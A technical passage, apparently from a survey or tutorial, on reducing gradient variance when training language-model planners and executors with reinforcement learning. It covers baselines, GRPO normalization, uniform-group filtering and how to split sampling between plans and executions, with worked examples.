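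There is a theoretical reason to expect higher variance when noise is treated as the action. For ordinary discrete choices, Struminsky and colleagues note that a score-function estimator has higher variance when it credits the underlying noise than when it credits the choice the noise produced. Soft tokens have no discrete choice to credit, so the comparison is indirect, but the extra variance may be part of why *Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports substantial stability problems with unconstrained Gumbel exploration. Gumbel noise has still become a common choice. *LEPO* (2026) uses it to sample soft reasoning steps before a discrete answer. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) combines it with backpropagation, so gradients from later reasoning steps reach the component that sets the temperature.

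Without noise, the plan has no score. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) explains that GRPO needs a log-probability for every step, and a plain soft token is not sampled from any distribution. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model that feeds its own internal vectors back in as four "thoughts" before it outputs any words. Those thoughts were deterministic, so GRPO's gradient reached only the words after them and the plan term was missing. To address this, the experiment added Gumbel noise to the 20 most likely tokens at each thought, picked one, and used a straight-through gradient.

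*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) instead gives the latent steps no score term of their own. The vectors in those steps have no tractable probability density, so the paper computes importance ratios only where the model writes text.

Soft plans also limit which executors a planner can use, because a soft token is a mixture of one model's embeddings. A model with different embeddings cannot process it, and a search engine cannot accept it as a query. A planner that delegates to other models or to tools must output discrete text, and its gradient still comes from sampled plans.

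## Subtracting a baseline at each level

In the two-plan example, the planner's single-sample gradient is very noisy, partly because failed attempts contribute nothing to it. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes failed attempts contribute to the gradient too.

### Why the average gradient stays the same

Let $b(x)$ be a number that may depend on the problem but not on the plan. Since a score averages to zero, the baseline adds nothing to the plan term on average:

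$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[b(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\big]=b(x)\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\big]=0.$$

The executor already has the plan in its input, so its baseline may depend on the plan as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\mathbb{E}_y\big[b(x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)\,\big|\,z\big]\Big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[b(x,z)\times 0\big]=0.$$

In both lines the baseline moves outside the inner average because its value is fixed before the model samples the choice. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, state that for longer sequences the baseline for an action may use any earlier states, actions and rewards. A baseline may also use rewards from other, independent attempts at the same problem, but not anything that depends on the choice itself. For instance, a baseline that varied with the length of the plan would change the planner's average gradient.

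### The best constant

Since the baseline leaves the mean of the estimate alone, the constant with the lowest variance is the one that minimizes the second moment. Write $s$ for the score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2s^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[r^2s^2]-2b\,\mathbb{E}[rs^2]+b^2\,\mathbb{E}[s^2].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r s^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

When the score is a vector, $s^2$ is its squared length. In the running example, $\mathbb{E}[s^2]=0.25\times0.75^2+0.75\times0.25^2=0.1875$ and $\mathbb{E}[rs^2]=0.25\times0.8\times0.75^2+0.75\times0.4\times0.25^2=0.1313$, so $b^*=0.7$. This is an average of the two plan values, weighted by probability times squared score. Plan A is less likely than B and its score is three times as large in magnitude, which raises the best constant above the mean reward of 0.5.

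The law of total variance splits the planner's single-sample variance for each choice of baseline:

| Baseline | From drawing the plan | From executing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0919 | 0.0338 | 0.1256 |
| Mean reward, 0.5 | 0.0075 | 0.0338 | 0.0413 |
| Best constant, 0.7 | 0 | 0.0338 | 0.0338 |

Subtracting the mean reward cuts the variance by two thirds, as much as tripling the number of samples would. With a baseline of 0.5, 65% of single samples push the policy toward plan A, compared with 20% without a baseline.

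The zero in the last row arises because there are only two plans. With exact plan values, a draw of A would contribute $0.75\times(0.8-0.7)=0.075$ and a draw of B $-0.25\times(0.4-0.7)=0.075$, so both would equal the true gradient. With three or more plans, a constant baseline usually can't achieve this. For any number of plans, no baseline changes the middle column, because shifting a given plan's rewards does not change their spread.

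Replacing the mean with the best constant reduces the variance only slightly here, and finding the best constant requires the length of each sample's score, which training code doesn't normally compute. Most methods therefore subtract an estimate of the mean. Keane and Gao prove that the expected reward is the optimal baseline for a single sample if every action has a score of the same length. They also found that the expected reward usually performs about as well as the optimal baseline, but that the optimal baseline can be better by an arbitrarily large factor.

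Subtracting a plan's value can increase the variance, as the executor in the running example shows. If plan A's success rate has its own logit, a success has a score of 0.2 and a failure has a score of −0.8. The gradient from one execution has a variance of 0.0064 with no baseline and 0.0576 after subtracting A's value of 0.8, which is nine times as much. The best constant baseline would be 0.2. For plan B, subtracting the value of 0.4 lowers the variance from 0.0864 to 0.0096. The variance rises for A because the magnitude of the score depends entirely on the outcome. A language model's successes and failures are both long texts, so the magnitude of its score should depend much less on the outcome. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that reward and score magnitude are uncorrelated and reports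 a statistical test in support.

### The plan value belongs to both levels

The executor's natural baseline is its average reward for the given plan, which is the plan value $q(z)$. The planner cannot use it. Subtracting $q(z)$ from the reward leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-q(z))\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[(q(z)-q(z))\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\big]=0,$$

so the planner would get pure noise. Differences in plan value are what it has to learn from, and the subtraction removes them.

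Writing the total advantage of an attempt as two differences makes the roles clear:

$$r-J=\underbrace{\big(q(z)-J\big)}_{\text{plan}}+\underbrace{\big(r-q(z)\big)}_{\text{execution}}.$$

The plan value enters the planner's advantage with a plus sign and the executor's with a minus sign. Suppose plan B succeeds. The attempt did 0.5 better than average, but the plan was 0.1 worse than average and the execution was 0.6 better than usual for that plan. A single flat baseline would give both the planner and the executor an advantage of +0.5, reinforcing a plan that should be discouraged. Over many samples, B's failures correct this, but the extra noise remains.

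*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to a stretch of actions in the middle of a task. A language model compares successful and failed attempts and picks a stretch that may have been decisive. The program then restores the environment to the points just before and just after that stretch, runs the current policy several times from each, and takes the difference in success rate as the credit. A written plan is the special case where the stretch comes first. Averaged over three agent tasks, the method scored 9.9% higher than GRPO in relative terms for a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% higher for a 4-billion-parameter one. It also scored higher than a version of GRPO that used the same extra budget for ordinary attempts.

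### Nested groups

Neither $J$ nor $q(z)$ is known during training, but a program that samples $M$ plans and $K$ executions of each can estimate both. Let $\hat q_i$ be the mean reward of plan $i$. The planner compares $\hat q_i$ with the averages of the other plans. The executor compares each reward with the other rewards earned under the same plan:

$$A_i^{\text{plan}}=\hat q_i-\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat q_j,\qquad A_{ik}^{\text{exec}}=r_{ik}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l\neq k}r_{il}.$$

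Here is one possible draw with $M=4$ and $K=4$:

| Plan | Rewards | Average | Planner's advantage | Executor's advantage: success | Executor's advantage: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | +0.42 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

The executor gets little credit for a success with the good plan and a lot for a lone success with a poor plan. The planner's comparison is still noisy. In the third row, B came out slightly ahead of the other plans by luck.

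Leaving a sample out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that sample. Wouter Kool and colleagues proposed this leave-one-out estimator, RLOO, in 2019. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied it to language models, and it consistently outperformed PPO on dialogue and summarization tasks. PPO is more complicated and also trains a critic, a model that predicts reward.

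The leave-one-out baseline adds no sampling, because the program needs the other samples anyway, but it is a noisy estimate of the mean reward. With four plans run once each, the planner's gradient has a variance of 0.0314 without a baseline, 0.0147 with leave-one-out and 0.0103 with the true mean of 0.5. So even with four samples, leave-one-out gives most of the reduction that the true mean would. The resulting gradient estimate is the ordinary sample covariance between reward and score, which makes sense because the true gradient is their covariance.

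GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the sample being judged. That looks like a violation of the rule, but the damage is only a constant factor. The group mean is $\mu=\frac{1}{M}\big(\hat q_i+(M-1)b_i\big)$, where $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline, so

$$\hat q_i-\mu=\frac{M-1}{M}\,\big(\hat q_i-b_i\big).$$

The group mean includes each sample's own reward, so subtracting it cancels $1/M$ of that sample's advantage. For four plans, the average planner gradient falls from 0.075 to 0.056 and keeps its direction. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proves this and notes that adjusting the learning rate can compensate for the factor $(M-1)/M$. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the practical differences between RLOO and GRPO lie mainly in other parts of the training recipe.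 Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower gradient variance for the group mean than for leave-one-out, but the ratio of the two variances is exactly $((n-1)/n)^2$ for $n$ samples, because the group-mean estimator is the leave-one-out estimator multiplied by $(n-1)/n$.

When $M \neq K$, subtracting group means shrinks the planner's and executor's terms by different factors, so a single learning rate cannot correct for both. With $M=4$ and $K=2$, the planner's term shrinks to 75% and the executor's to 50%. If the two share parameters, this changes the balance between planning and execution. Using leave-one-out baselines or setting $M=K$ avoids the problem.

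Pooling all $MK$ attempts into one flat group causes a related imbalance. For $M=K=4$, a baseline that leaves out only the attempt being judged averages the rewards of the other 15, three of which ran the same plan. Those three rewards depend on the planner's choice, so subtracting them shrinks the planner's average gradient to $12/15$ of its true size. The executor's average gradient is unaffected. With two plans and eight executions of each, the factor is $8/15$. To avoid this shrinkage, the planner's baseline should leave out every execution of the plan being judged.

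### A test of nested credit

Wu and Lu trained an 8-billion-parameter planner with almost exactly this scheme. The planner first breaks a problem into subtasks without any information about its workers, a pool of six frozen language models. It then receives a summary of how well the pool suits each subtask and chooses an arrangement for each one: a single worker, an ensemble, a debate, a selection among candidate answers, or a draft with reviewers. The decomposition corresponds to the plan $z$. The planner writes only the arrangements in the execution, and the workers supply the rest.

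For each problem, they sampled 8 decompositions and 8 sets of arrangements per decomposition, for 64 complete runs in total. With 16 problems per step and 400 steps, training took about 410,000 runs. A decomposition's advantage is its average result minus the mean over the 8 decompositions. An arrangement's advantage is its own reward minus the mean over the 8 arrangements of the same decomposition. Because both groups have 8 members, using group means as baselines scales both advantages by the same factor, 7/8.

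The arrangement and the decomposition have different rewards, which departs from the single objective $J$. The arrangement's reward is the quality of the result times $e^{-0.01c}$, where $c$ is the number of worker calls, while the decomposition's reward is quality alone. Wu and Lu argue that the arrangements directly determine the number of calls, and that a finer or coarser decomposition isn't better in itself.

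Their ablation adds one component at a time, with the same number of runs for each version. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Version | Average score | Worker calls |
|---|---|---|
| Both decisions in one pass | 48.5 | 6.29 |
| Two stages, shared outcome reward | 49.2 | 7.33 |
| With information on the worker pool | 49.6 | 7.52 |
| With separate credit for each stage | 51.9 | 7.78 |
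| With the cost penalty (full method) | 51.5 | 5.35 |

Separate credit gave the largest gain, 2.3 points, and changed only the advantages. This is fairly direct evidence for nested baselines, although the table has no error bars. The gain was 3.4 points on benchmarks similar to the training data and 2.0 on the others. Wu and Lu also compared the full method with one that edits a single field of the plan, reruns the plan and credits the edited text with the difference. That version scored 49.2, but it also planned in one pass, so the comparison doesn't isolate the credit rule.

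Much of what the planner learned was how to decompose tasks. When every subtask was assigned to a single worker, the trained system still scored 50.4 and used only 1.68 calls.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO has one more step. It divides the centered reward by the standard deviation of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

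Here $G$ is the group size, so it corresponds to $M$ for plans and $K$ for executions. This division is not a baseline, and the proof above doesn't cover it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out its effect for 0/1 rewards. If $k$ of the $G$ attempts succeed, the update for that problem is

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

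where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the mean scores of the successes and the failures. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight, an even split then counts 2.3 times as much as a single success. With the division it counts only 1.5 times as much.

Bay and Yearick show that, for large groups, the division in effect makes training maximize the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over problems instead of the average success rate $p$. They credit this result to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. A small improvement in $p$ is then weighted by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a problem with a 50% success rate and 4.6 for one with 5% or 95%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this uneven weighting a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposes Dr. GRPO, a version without the division.

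Dividing by the standard deviation has a worse effect for plans. Suppose all four sampled plans amount to plan B, which happens 32% of the time in the example. Each has a true value of 0.4, but with four executions each, their averages might be 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 by luck. Centering gives ±0.125, and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.125, gives ±1. If the plans really differ, with values of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the result is +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. The mean squared advantage is 1 in both groups, so the update is no weaker when the plans differ only by luck.

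If the four plans were identical, this would do no harm, because they would have the same score and the advantages sum to zero. But a language model is more likely to write four paraphrases. Their scores differ, so the update pushes the planner at full strength toward whichever wording happened to get the highest reward.

Running each plan more often doesn't help. Going from 4 executions to 64 lowers the standard deviation of each average from 0.245 to 0.061, but the division then scales the differences back up to 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two samples in a group, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference. Averages of 0.50 and 0.45 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0.

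### The case for and against

Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give the best theoretical argument for the division. They show that it acts as an adaptive step size, with longer steps on problems where the expected reward curves less. They also prove that, under mild conditions, training with it converges faster than REINFORCE without normalization. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, however, the normalization schemes were statistically indistinguishable.

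Dividing by $\sigma$ also helps with hard problems. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with a single trainable logit and a starting difficulty taken from a real mathematics dataset. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Some of this gain may come from larger steps, since $\sigma$ is never more than 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every step.

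Sources also disagree about which version is neutral. *DisCO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias because it keeps a weight of $p(1-p)$, while Bay and Yearick describe the same weighting as flat. The algebra is not in dispute. The weight $p(1-p)$ is the derivative of the success rate with respect to its logit, so it appears in any method that follows the gradient of the plain success rate. It counts as a bias if the goal is to give every problem equal influence rather than to maximize the average success rate.

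Most of the experimental evidence against dividing by the standard deviation comes from graded rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models the reward as true quality plus noise. Under this model, the division amplifies the noise when differences in true quality are small. With a learned reward model, removing the division raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. Removing it made little difference with 0/1 rewards on mathematics problems.

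Dividing by each group's standard deviation can give similar advantages to groups with very different reward spreads. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Replacing the division with a fixed multiplier led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward, though the paper considers the division often reasonable for pass/fail rewards. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that training worked about equally well with and without the division as long as the rewards stayed spread out. When the standard deviation became very small, dividing by it made the updates too large.

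With a 0/1 answer checker, the executor is in the safe category but the planner is not. The planner's reward is $\hat q_i$, an average over a few runs, so it is graded and has noise of variance $q(1-q)/K$ even when the checker never makes a mistake. The evidence from graded rewards therefore applies to plans, and it favors centering without dividing. Wu and Lu trained both of their stages this way.

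### Groups with no signal

If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, with or without the division. For a success rate $p$ this happens with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

Four executions of plan A all succeed or all fail $0.8^4+0.2^4=41\%$ of the time, and four executions of B do so 16% of the time. Many problems in real datasets are far easier or harder than this. Bay and Yearick used 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at each of 215,608 mathematics problems. In groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. In groups of 64, 17% would still give none, and the model solved 11% of the problems either every time or never.

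Small side rewards can cause problems in these groups. *EFRame* (2025) notes that when the reward includes a length term and all the answers are wrong, the shortest one gets a positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. Under Wu and Lu's cost penalty, two successful runs with five and six worker calls earn 0.951 and 0.942. Centering gives them advantages of about ±0.005, slightly favoring the run with fewer calls, but dividing would scale these to ±1. Wu and Lu's penalty multiplies the quality instead of being subtracted from it, so failed runs all get zero however many calls they make.

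Adding artificial zero-reward samples to a group in which every answer was correct doesn't seem to help. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes this method. Adding one such sample to eight correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight raises it to 0.97, but the larger advantages did not improve performance. A better remedy for groups that always fail is a reward with partial credit. On a travel-planning benchmark where their workers almost never passed the full test, Wu and Lu rewarded the share of constraints that a trip satisfied.

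The most common response is to filter. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups with uniform outcomes and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. The benefit comes from the replacements, which require extra generation; the discarded groups would have contributed zero anyway. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, filtering gave the fastest learning but required 3.5 times as many samples. Other methods try to predict which problems will be uninformative and skip them before generating anything.

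Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that when only groups with mixed outcomes are kept, the group mean is a biased estimate of the success rate. For four executions of plan A, it averages 0.66 instead of 0.8 because the filter removes every group in which all four succeed. Failures on easy problems therefore get too small a penalty, and successes on hard problems get too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. They propose giving more weight to hard problems, based on a running estimate of difficulty, and report improvements on five mathematics benchmarks.

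This bias may or may not misdirect training, depending on where the replacement groups come from. Before filtering, the average gradient is correct up to the factor $(G-1)/G$, and the discarded groups added nothing to it. If the program replaces each discarded group with one for a fresh problem drawn at random, the average update gets larger but keeps its direction. In the groups that remain, successes on a hard problem receive less credit but are more common than usual, and these effects cancel. If the program instead resamples the same problem until the outcomes differ, it multiplies that problem's weight by $1/(1-p^G-(1-p)^G)$. In groups of eight, this factor is about 3 for a problem with a 5% success rate and almost exactly 1 for one with a 50% success rate.

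A nested scheme needs a separate filter for each level. If all four executions of plan A succeed and all four executions of plan B fail, neither group provides a learning signal for the executor. But discarding both groups would also remove the clearest comparison the planner could get.

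## How many plans to sample and how many executions of each

Once the baseline is chosen, the noise in the planner's gradient depends on how the program divides its sampling budget between drawing more plans and executing each plan more times.

### The variance with M plans and K executions

Suppose the program samples $M$ plans, runs each one $K$ times and subtracts a fixed baseline $b$. Each plan contributes its score $s(z)$ times $\hat q-b$, where $\hat q$ is the mean of its $K$ rewards. Write $\sigma^2(z)$ for the variance of a single reward under plan $z$. Averaging $K$ independent executions divides it by $K$, the law of total variance adds the part that comes from drawing the plan, and averaging over $M$ independent plans divides everything by $M$:

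$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{M}\left(V_{\text{plan}}+\frac{V_{\text{exec}}}{K}\right),$$

$$V_{\text{plan}}=\operatorname{Var}_z\big((q(z)-b)\,s(z)\big),\qquad V_{\text{exec}}=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\lVert s(z)\rVert^2\,\sigma^2(z)\big].$$

When the score is a vector, the variance here means the sum of the variances of its components.

In the running example with a baseline of 0.5, $V_{\text{plan}}=0.0075$ and $V_{\text{exec}}=0.03375$. Here are five ways to spend 16 executions:

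| Plans | Executions of each | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.0030 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0040 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.0059 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.0096 |

The execution noise is $V_{\text{exec}}/(MK)$, which is the same in every row because $MK=16$. Only $V_{\text{plan}}/M$ changes, and it is smallest when every execution has its own plan. So if sampling a plan took no compute, running the same plan twice would never help the planner.

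### When plans cost something

Let $c_z$ be the cost of generating a plan and $c_y$ the cost of one execution. A budget $C$ pays for $M=C/(c_z+Kc_y)$ plans, and substituting this into the variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{C}\,(c_z+Kc_y)\left(V_{\text{plan}}+\frac{V_{\text{exec}}}{K}\right).$$

Multiplied out, the product has one term that grows with $K$, $Kc_yV_{\text{plan}}$, and one that shrinks, $c_zV_{\text{exec}}/K$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

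$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{exec}}\;c_z}{V_{\text{plan}}\;c_y}}.$$

If a plan costs as much as an execution, the example gives $K^*=\sqrt{4.5}\approx2.1$. A budget of 48 units, with each plan and each execution costing one unit, confirms it:

| Executions per plan | Plans | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.00172 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.00152 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.00156 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.00178 |

The minimum is shallow, so a rough estimate of $K^*$ is good enough. Running each plan once is 13% worse than running it twice, and running it five times is 17% worse. A leave-one-out baseline adds about 6% to the variance with 24 plans and 20% with 8, which slightly favors sampling more plans.

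Since $K$ is a whole number, the exact rule is to go from $K$ to $K+1$ executions as long as $K(K+1)$ is less than $V_{\text{exec}}c_z/(V_{\text{plan}}c_y)$. *On Many-Actions Policy Gradient* (Nauman and Cygan, 2022) derives an equivalent condition for choosing between sampling more actions per state and visiting more states in ordinary reinforcement learning. For tasks with a single decision per state, it proves that extra actions are never the better choice if an extra action takes as many resources as a new state. A new plan needs its own first execution, so it takes more resources than one extra execution of an existing plan, unless generating the plan takes none.

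They also measured the two parts of the variance on six simulated control tasks. The part that extra actions can reduce made up 61% to 99% of the variance, depending on the task. They then compared two actions in each of 1,024 states with one action in each of 2,048. Two actions per state led to a higher best score on four tasks. The clearest failure was on Reacher, where the best score was 428 with two actions per state and 776 with one. On that task, 39% of the variance could be reduced only by visiting more states. The formula predicts this pattern, although these tasks have many steps and correlations between the steps also affect the variance.

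### What pushes K up

The length of the plan has the most obvious influence on $K^*$. With the example's variances, $K^*=6$ when a plan takes eight times as much compute as an execution. For a 2,000-token reasoning trace followed by a 20-token answer, $K^*\approx21$ if compute is proportional to tokens. The search agent's plan in *Plan Before Search* is under 3% of the tokens in an attempt, so $K^*$ would be about 0.4 and each plan should be executed once.

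However, some tokens take more training time than others. Nguyen and colleagues timed a training step for a 7-billion-parameter model and found that sampling took 60% of the time, with the rest spent recomputing log-probabilities and updating the parameters. A frozen executor only needs sampling, so if the planner and executor are the same size, a plan token takes about 1.7 times as long as an execution token. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) is further evidence that the stages after sampling use a lot of compute. Its method sampled the same number of outputs but cut total training compute by about 48% without losing accuracy.

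Executions of the same plan also begin with the same text, which is the problem followed by the plan. Inference software can process this text once, keep the result in memory and start all $K$ executions from there. $c_z$ then includes the processing of that text and any other setup the executions share, such as preparing a sandbox for code.

Training the executor is another reason to raise $K$. Its within-plan baseline requires at least two executions of each plan. If rewards and scores are roughly unrelated, the execution noise in the executor's gradient is proportional to $1/(M(K-1))$, so the baseline in effect uses up one execution per plan. Of 16 executions in total, this leaves the equivalent of 8 when $K=2$, 12 when $K=4$ and 14 when $K=8$. But the executor's average gradient also differs from plan to plan, and only sampling more plans can reduce the noise this adds.

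*Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) restarts an agent from $M$ intermediate points of an attempt and samples $K$ continuations from each. According to its theory, the best choice is as many branch points as possible with only two continuations each, but four to eight continuations worked best in practice. The paper attributes this to another setting that limits the number of branch points. The proof may also overstate the penalty for a larger $K$, because it uses the variance of a single continuation's advantage for each branch point. If the gradient averages over all $K$ continuations, the variance is again proportional to $1/(M(K-1))$. The paper's budget fixes $M(K-1)$, so by this calculation $K$ doesn't affect the variance.

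Filtering strengthens the case for a larger $K$. The executor gets no signal when all executions of a plan have the same outcome. With two executions, this happens 52% of the time for plan B and 68% for plan A. With eight, it happens 2% and 17% of the time. A program that resamples plan B until the outcomes differ needs an average of 2.1 groups of executions when $K=2$ and 1.2 when $K=4$.

Han and colleagues tested different values of $K$ for a planner with a frozen executor. Their reward includes an "uplift" term, which compares the executor's success rate with and without the plan. The average score over four programming benchmarks was highest with three comparisons per plan. It was 1.14 points lower with one and 1.71 points lower with five. They attribute the lower score with one comparison to noise, and the lower score with five to a more conservative signal, in which small differences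 between plans average out.

The first explanation fits the formula, but the second is doubtful because an average of five is no more biased than an average of three and is less noisy. The differences are also small. HumanEval has the largest drops, and its 5.49-point loss with five comparisons amounts to nine of its 164 problems. The result supports running a plan more than once, but it is weak evidence that five is too many.

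### Estimating both parts from a pilot batch

A program can estimate $V_{\text{plan}}$ and $V_{\text{exec}}$ before training by running several plans at least twice each. For a plan with $k$ successes in $K$ executions, an unbiased estimate of the reward's variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{k(K-k)}{K(K-1)}.$$

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?*, use this formula to estimate the reward variance of a whole problem. For plans, the steps are:

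1. Multiply each plan's $\hat\sigma^2$ by the squared length of its score and average over plans. This estimates $V_{\text{exec}}$.
2. Compute each plan's gradient contribution, $(\hat q-b)\,s$, and take the sample variance over plans, dividing by $M-1$. This estimates $V_{\text{plan}}+V_{\text{exec}}/K$.
3. Subtract the first estimate divided by $K$. The remainder estimates $V_{\text{plan}}$.

The subtraction is necessary because plans with identical values still get different averages by chance. It also makes the estimate of $V_{\text{plan}}$ very noisy. For the earlier draw of four plans with four executions each, the estimate of $V_{\text{exec}}$ is 0.048, against a true value of 0.034. The estimate of $V_{\text{plan}}$ is −0.006, even though a variance can't be negative.

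The remedy is to average each part over many problems before taking the ratio. A pilot with 200 problems, four plans per problem and four executions per plan takes 3,200 runs, less than 1% of the roughly 410,000 that Wu and Lu used for training.

Computing a separate gradient for every plan is awkward in most training code. If the scores have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, rewards alone are enough to estimate $K^*$, by comparing the average variance within plans with the variance of the plan values. In the two-plan example these are 0.22 and 0.03, so the estimate is 2.7 instead of 2.1. This makes little difference because the minimum is shallow.

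The ratio changes during training, so it needs to be estimated again as training proceeds. With a baseline equal to the mean reward, $K^*$ in the example falls to about 1.3 when the planner picks A 95% of the time.

### Giving some plans more executions than others

So far every plan has received the same number of executions. Suppose instead that plan $i$ gets $K_i$ executions, each costing $c_i$, and adds $a_i/K_i$ to the variance, where $a_i=\lVert s_i\rVert^2\sigma_i^2$. Minimizing the sum of $a_i/K_i$ for a fixed total cost gives

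$$K_i\propto\sqrt{\frac{a_i}{c_i}}=\frac{\lVert s_i\rVert\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt{c_i}}.$$

Statisticians call this square-root rule Neyman allocation. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) derives it for continuations of a partly written output, of which a plan is a special case. It also warns against using entropy, a measure of how many different continuations the model might produce, to decide where to sample. A planner may write a hundred different plans that work equally well, leaving nothing to learn from comparing them.

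In the example, the rule gives plan A about 2.4 times as many executions as plan B and lowers the execution noise by 18% for the same average number of executions. *TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler criterion for both new attempts and continuations, $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the current chance of success. This would favor B, whose rewards vary more. The rules differ because $V(1-V)$ leaves out the length of the score, which is greater for A. Written plans probably differ less in score length, so the two rules should usually give more similar allocations.

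The program must fix $K_i$ before the rewards are known, or the plan's average reward can become biased. For example, if it ran each plan until the first success, the average would be 0.89 for A and 0.61 for B, and the gap would shrink from 0.40 to 0.28. Stopping early can still save a lot of generation. *C-GRPO* (2026), which adapts the number of attempts per problem using calibrated stopping thresholds, needed 49–70% fewer attempts than fixed-size GRPO at matched accuracy. A planner that used such a rule would need to correct its plan values for the bias.

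### One attempt per problem or eight

Most of the experimental evidence on allocation concerns problems rather than plans. The structure is the same, with a problem in place of the plan and an attempt in place of the execution. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, proved the corresponding formula. For a batch of $N$ attempts with $m$ attempts per problem,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{N}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}}+\frac{m}{N}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}.$$

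With a fixed baseline, $m=1$ is therefore always best. This is the same as the free-plan case, because drawing a new problem from the dataset takes almost no compute.

They checked this by training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for 20 steps with either one attempt per problem or eight attempts per problem on an eighth as many problems, which kept the total number of attempts the same. Both runs used a precomputed success rate for each problem as the baseline, so making eight attempts did not improve it. Exact gradient variance is impractical to compute at this scale, so they estimated it from the running averages that Adam keeps of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. The estimated variance was higher with eight attempts per problem at every step, and the gap was wider when the problems came from several domains than when they were all mathematics.

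This experiment isolates the effect of allocation well, but it measures noise over a short run, not final accuracy. The paper's longer training runs compared RLOO with two attempts per problem and DAPO with eight, using the same total number of attempts per step. On a 4-billion-parameter model, RLOO averaged 56.4% and DAPO 56.8%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, RLOO averaged 48.3% and DAPO 48.0%. So RLOO's greater variety of problems roughly made up for its much noisier baseline, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

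### Evidence for more attempts per problem

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion after about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They varied the number of attempts per problem (from 8 to 2,048), problems per batch and training steps. The best number of attempts rose with the total budget and then leveled off. On easier problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, 512 attempts gave the best result at the largest budgets. On hard problems the best number was smaller, because many extra attempts went to problems the model never solved.

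*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found the same trend over a narrower range. Among group sizes from 4 to 32, small groups worked better at low compute budgets and large groups at high ones.

Cheng and colleagues agree that theory favors more training steps over more attempts when each problem has its own independent parameters. They attribute the discrepancy to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem hurts on another. After training on the easier set, the model almost never solved some problems that it had originally solved 30–60% of the time. With more attempts per problem, progress was more even.

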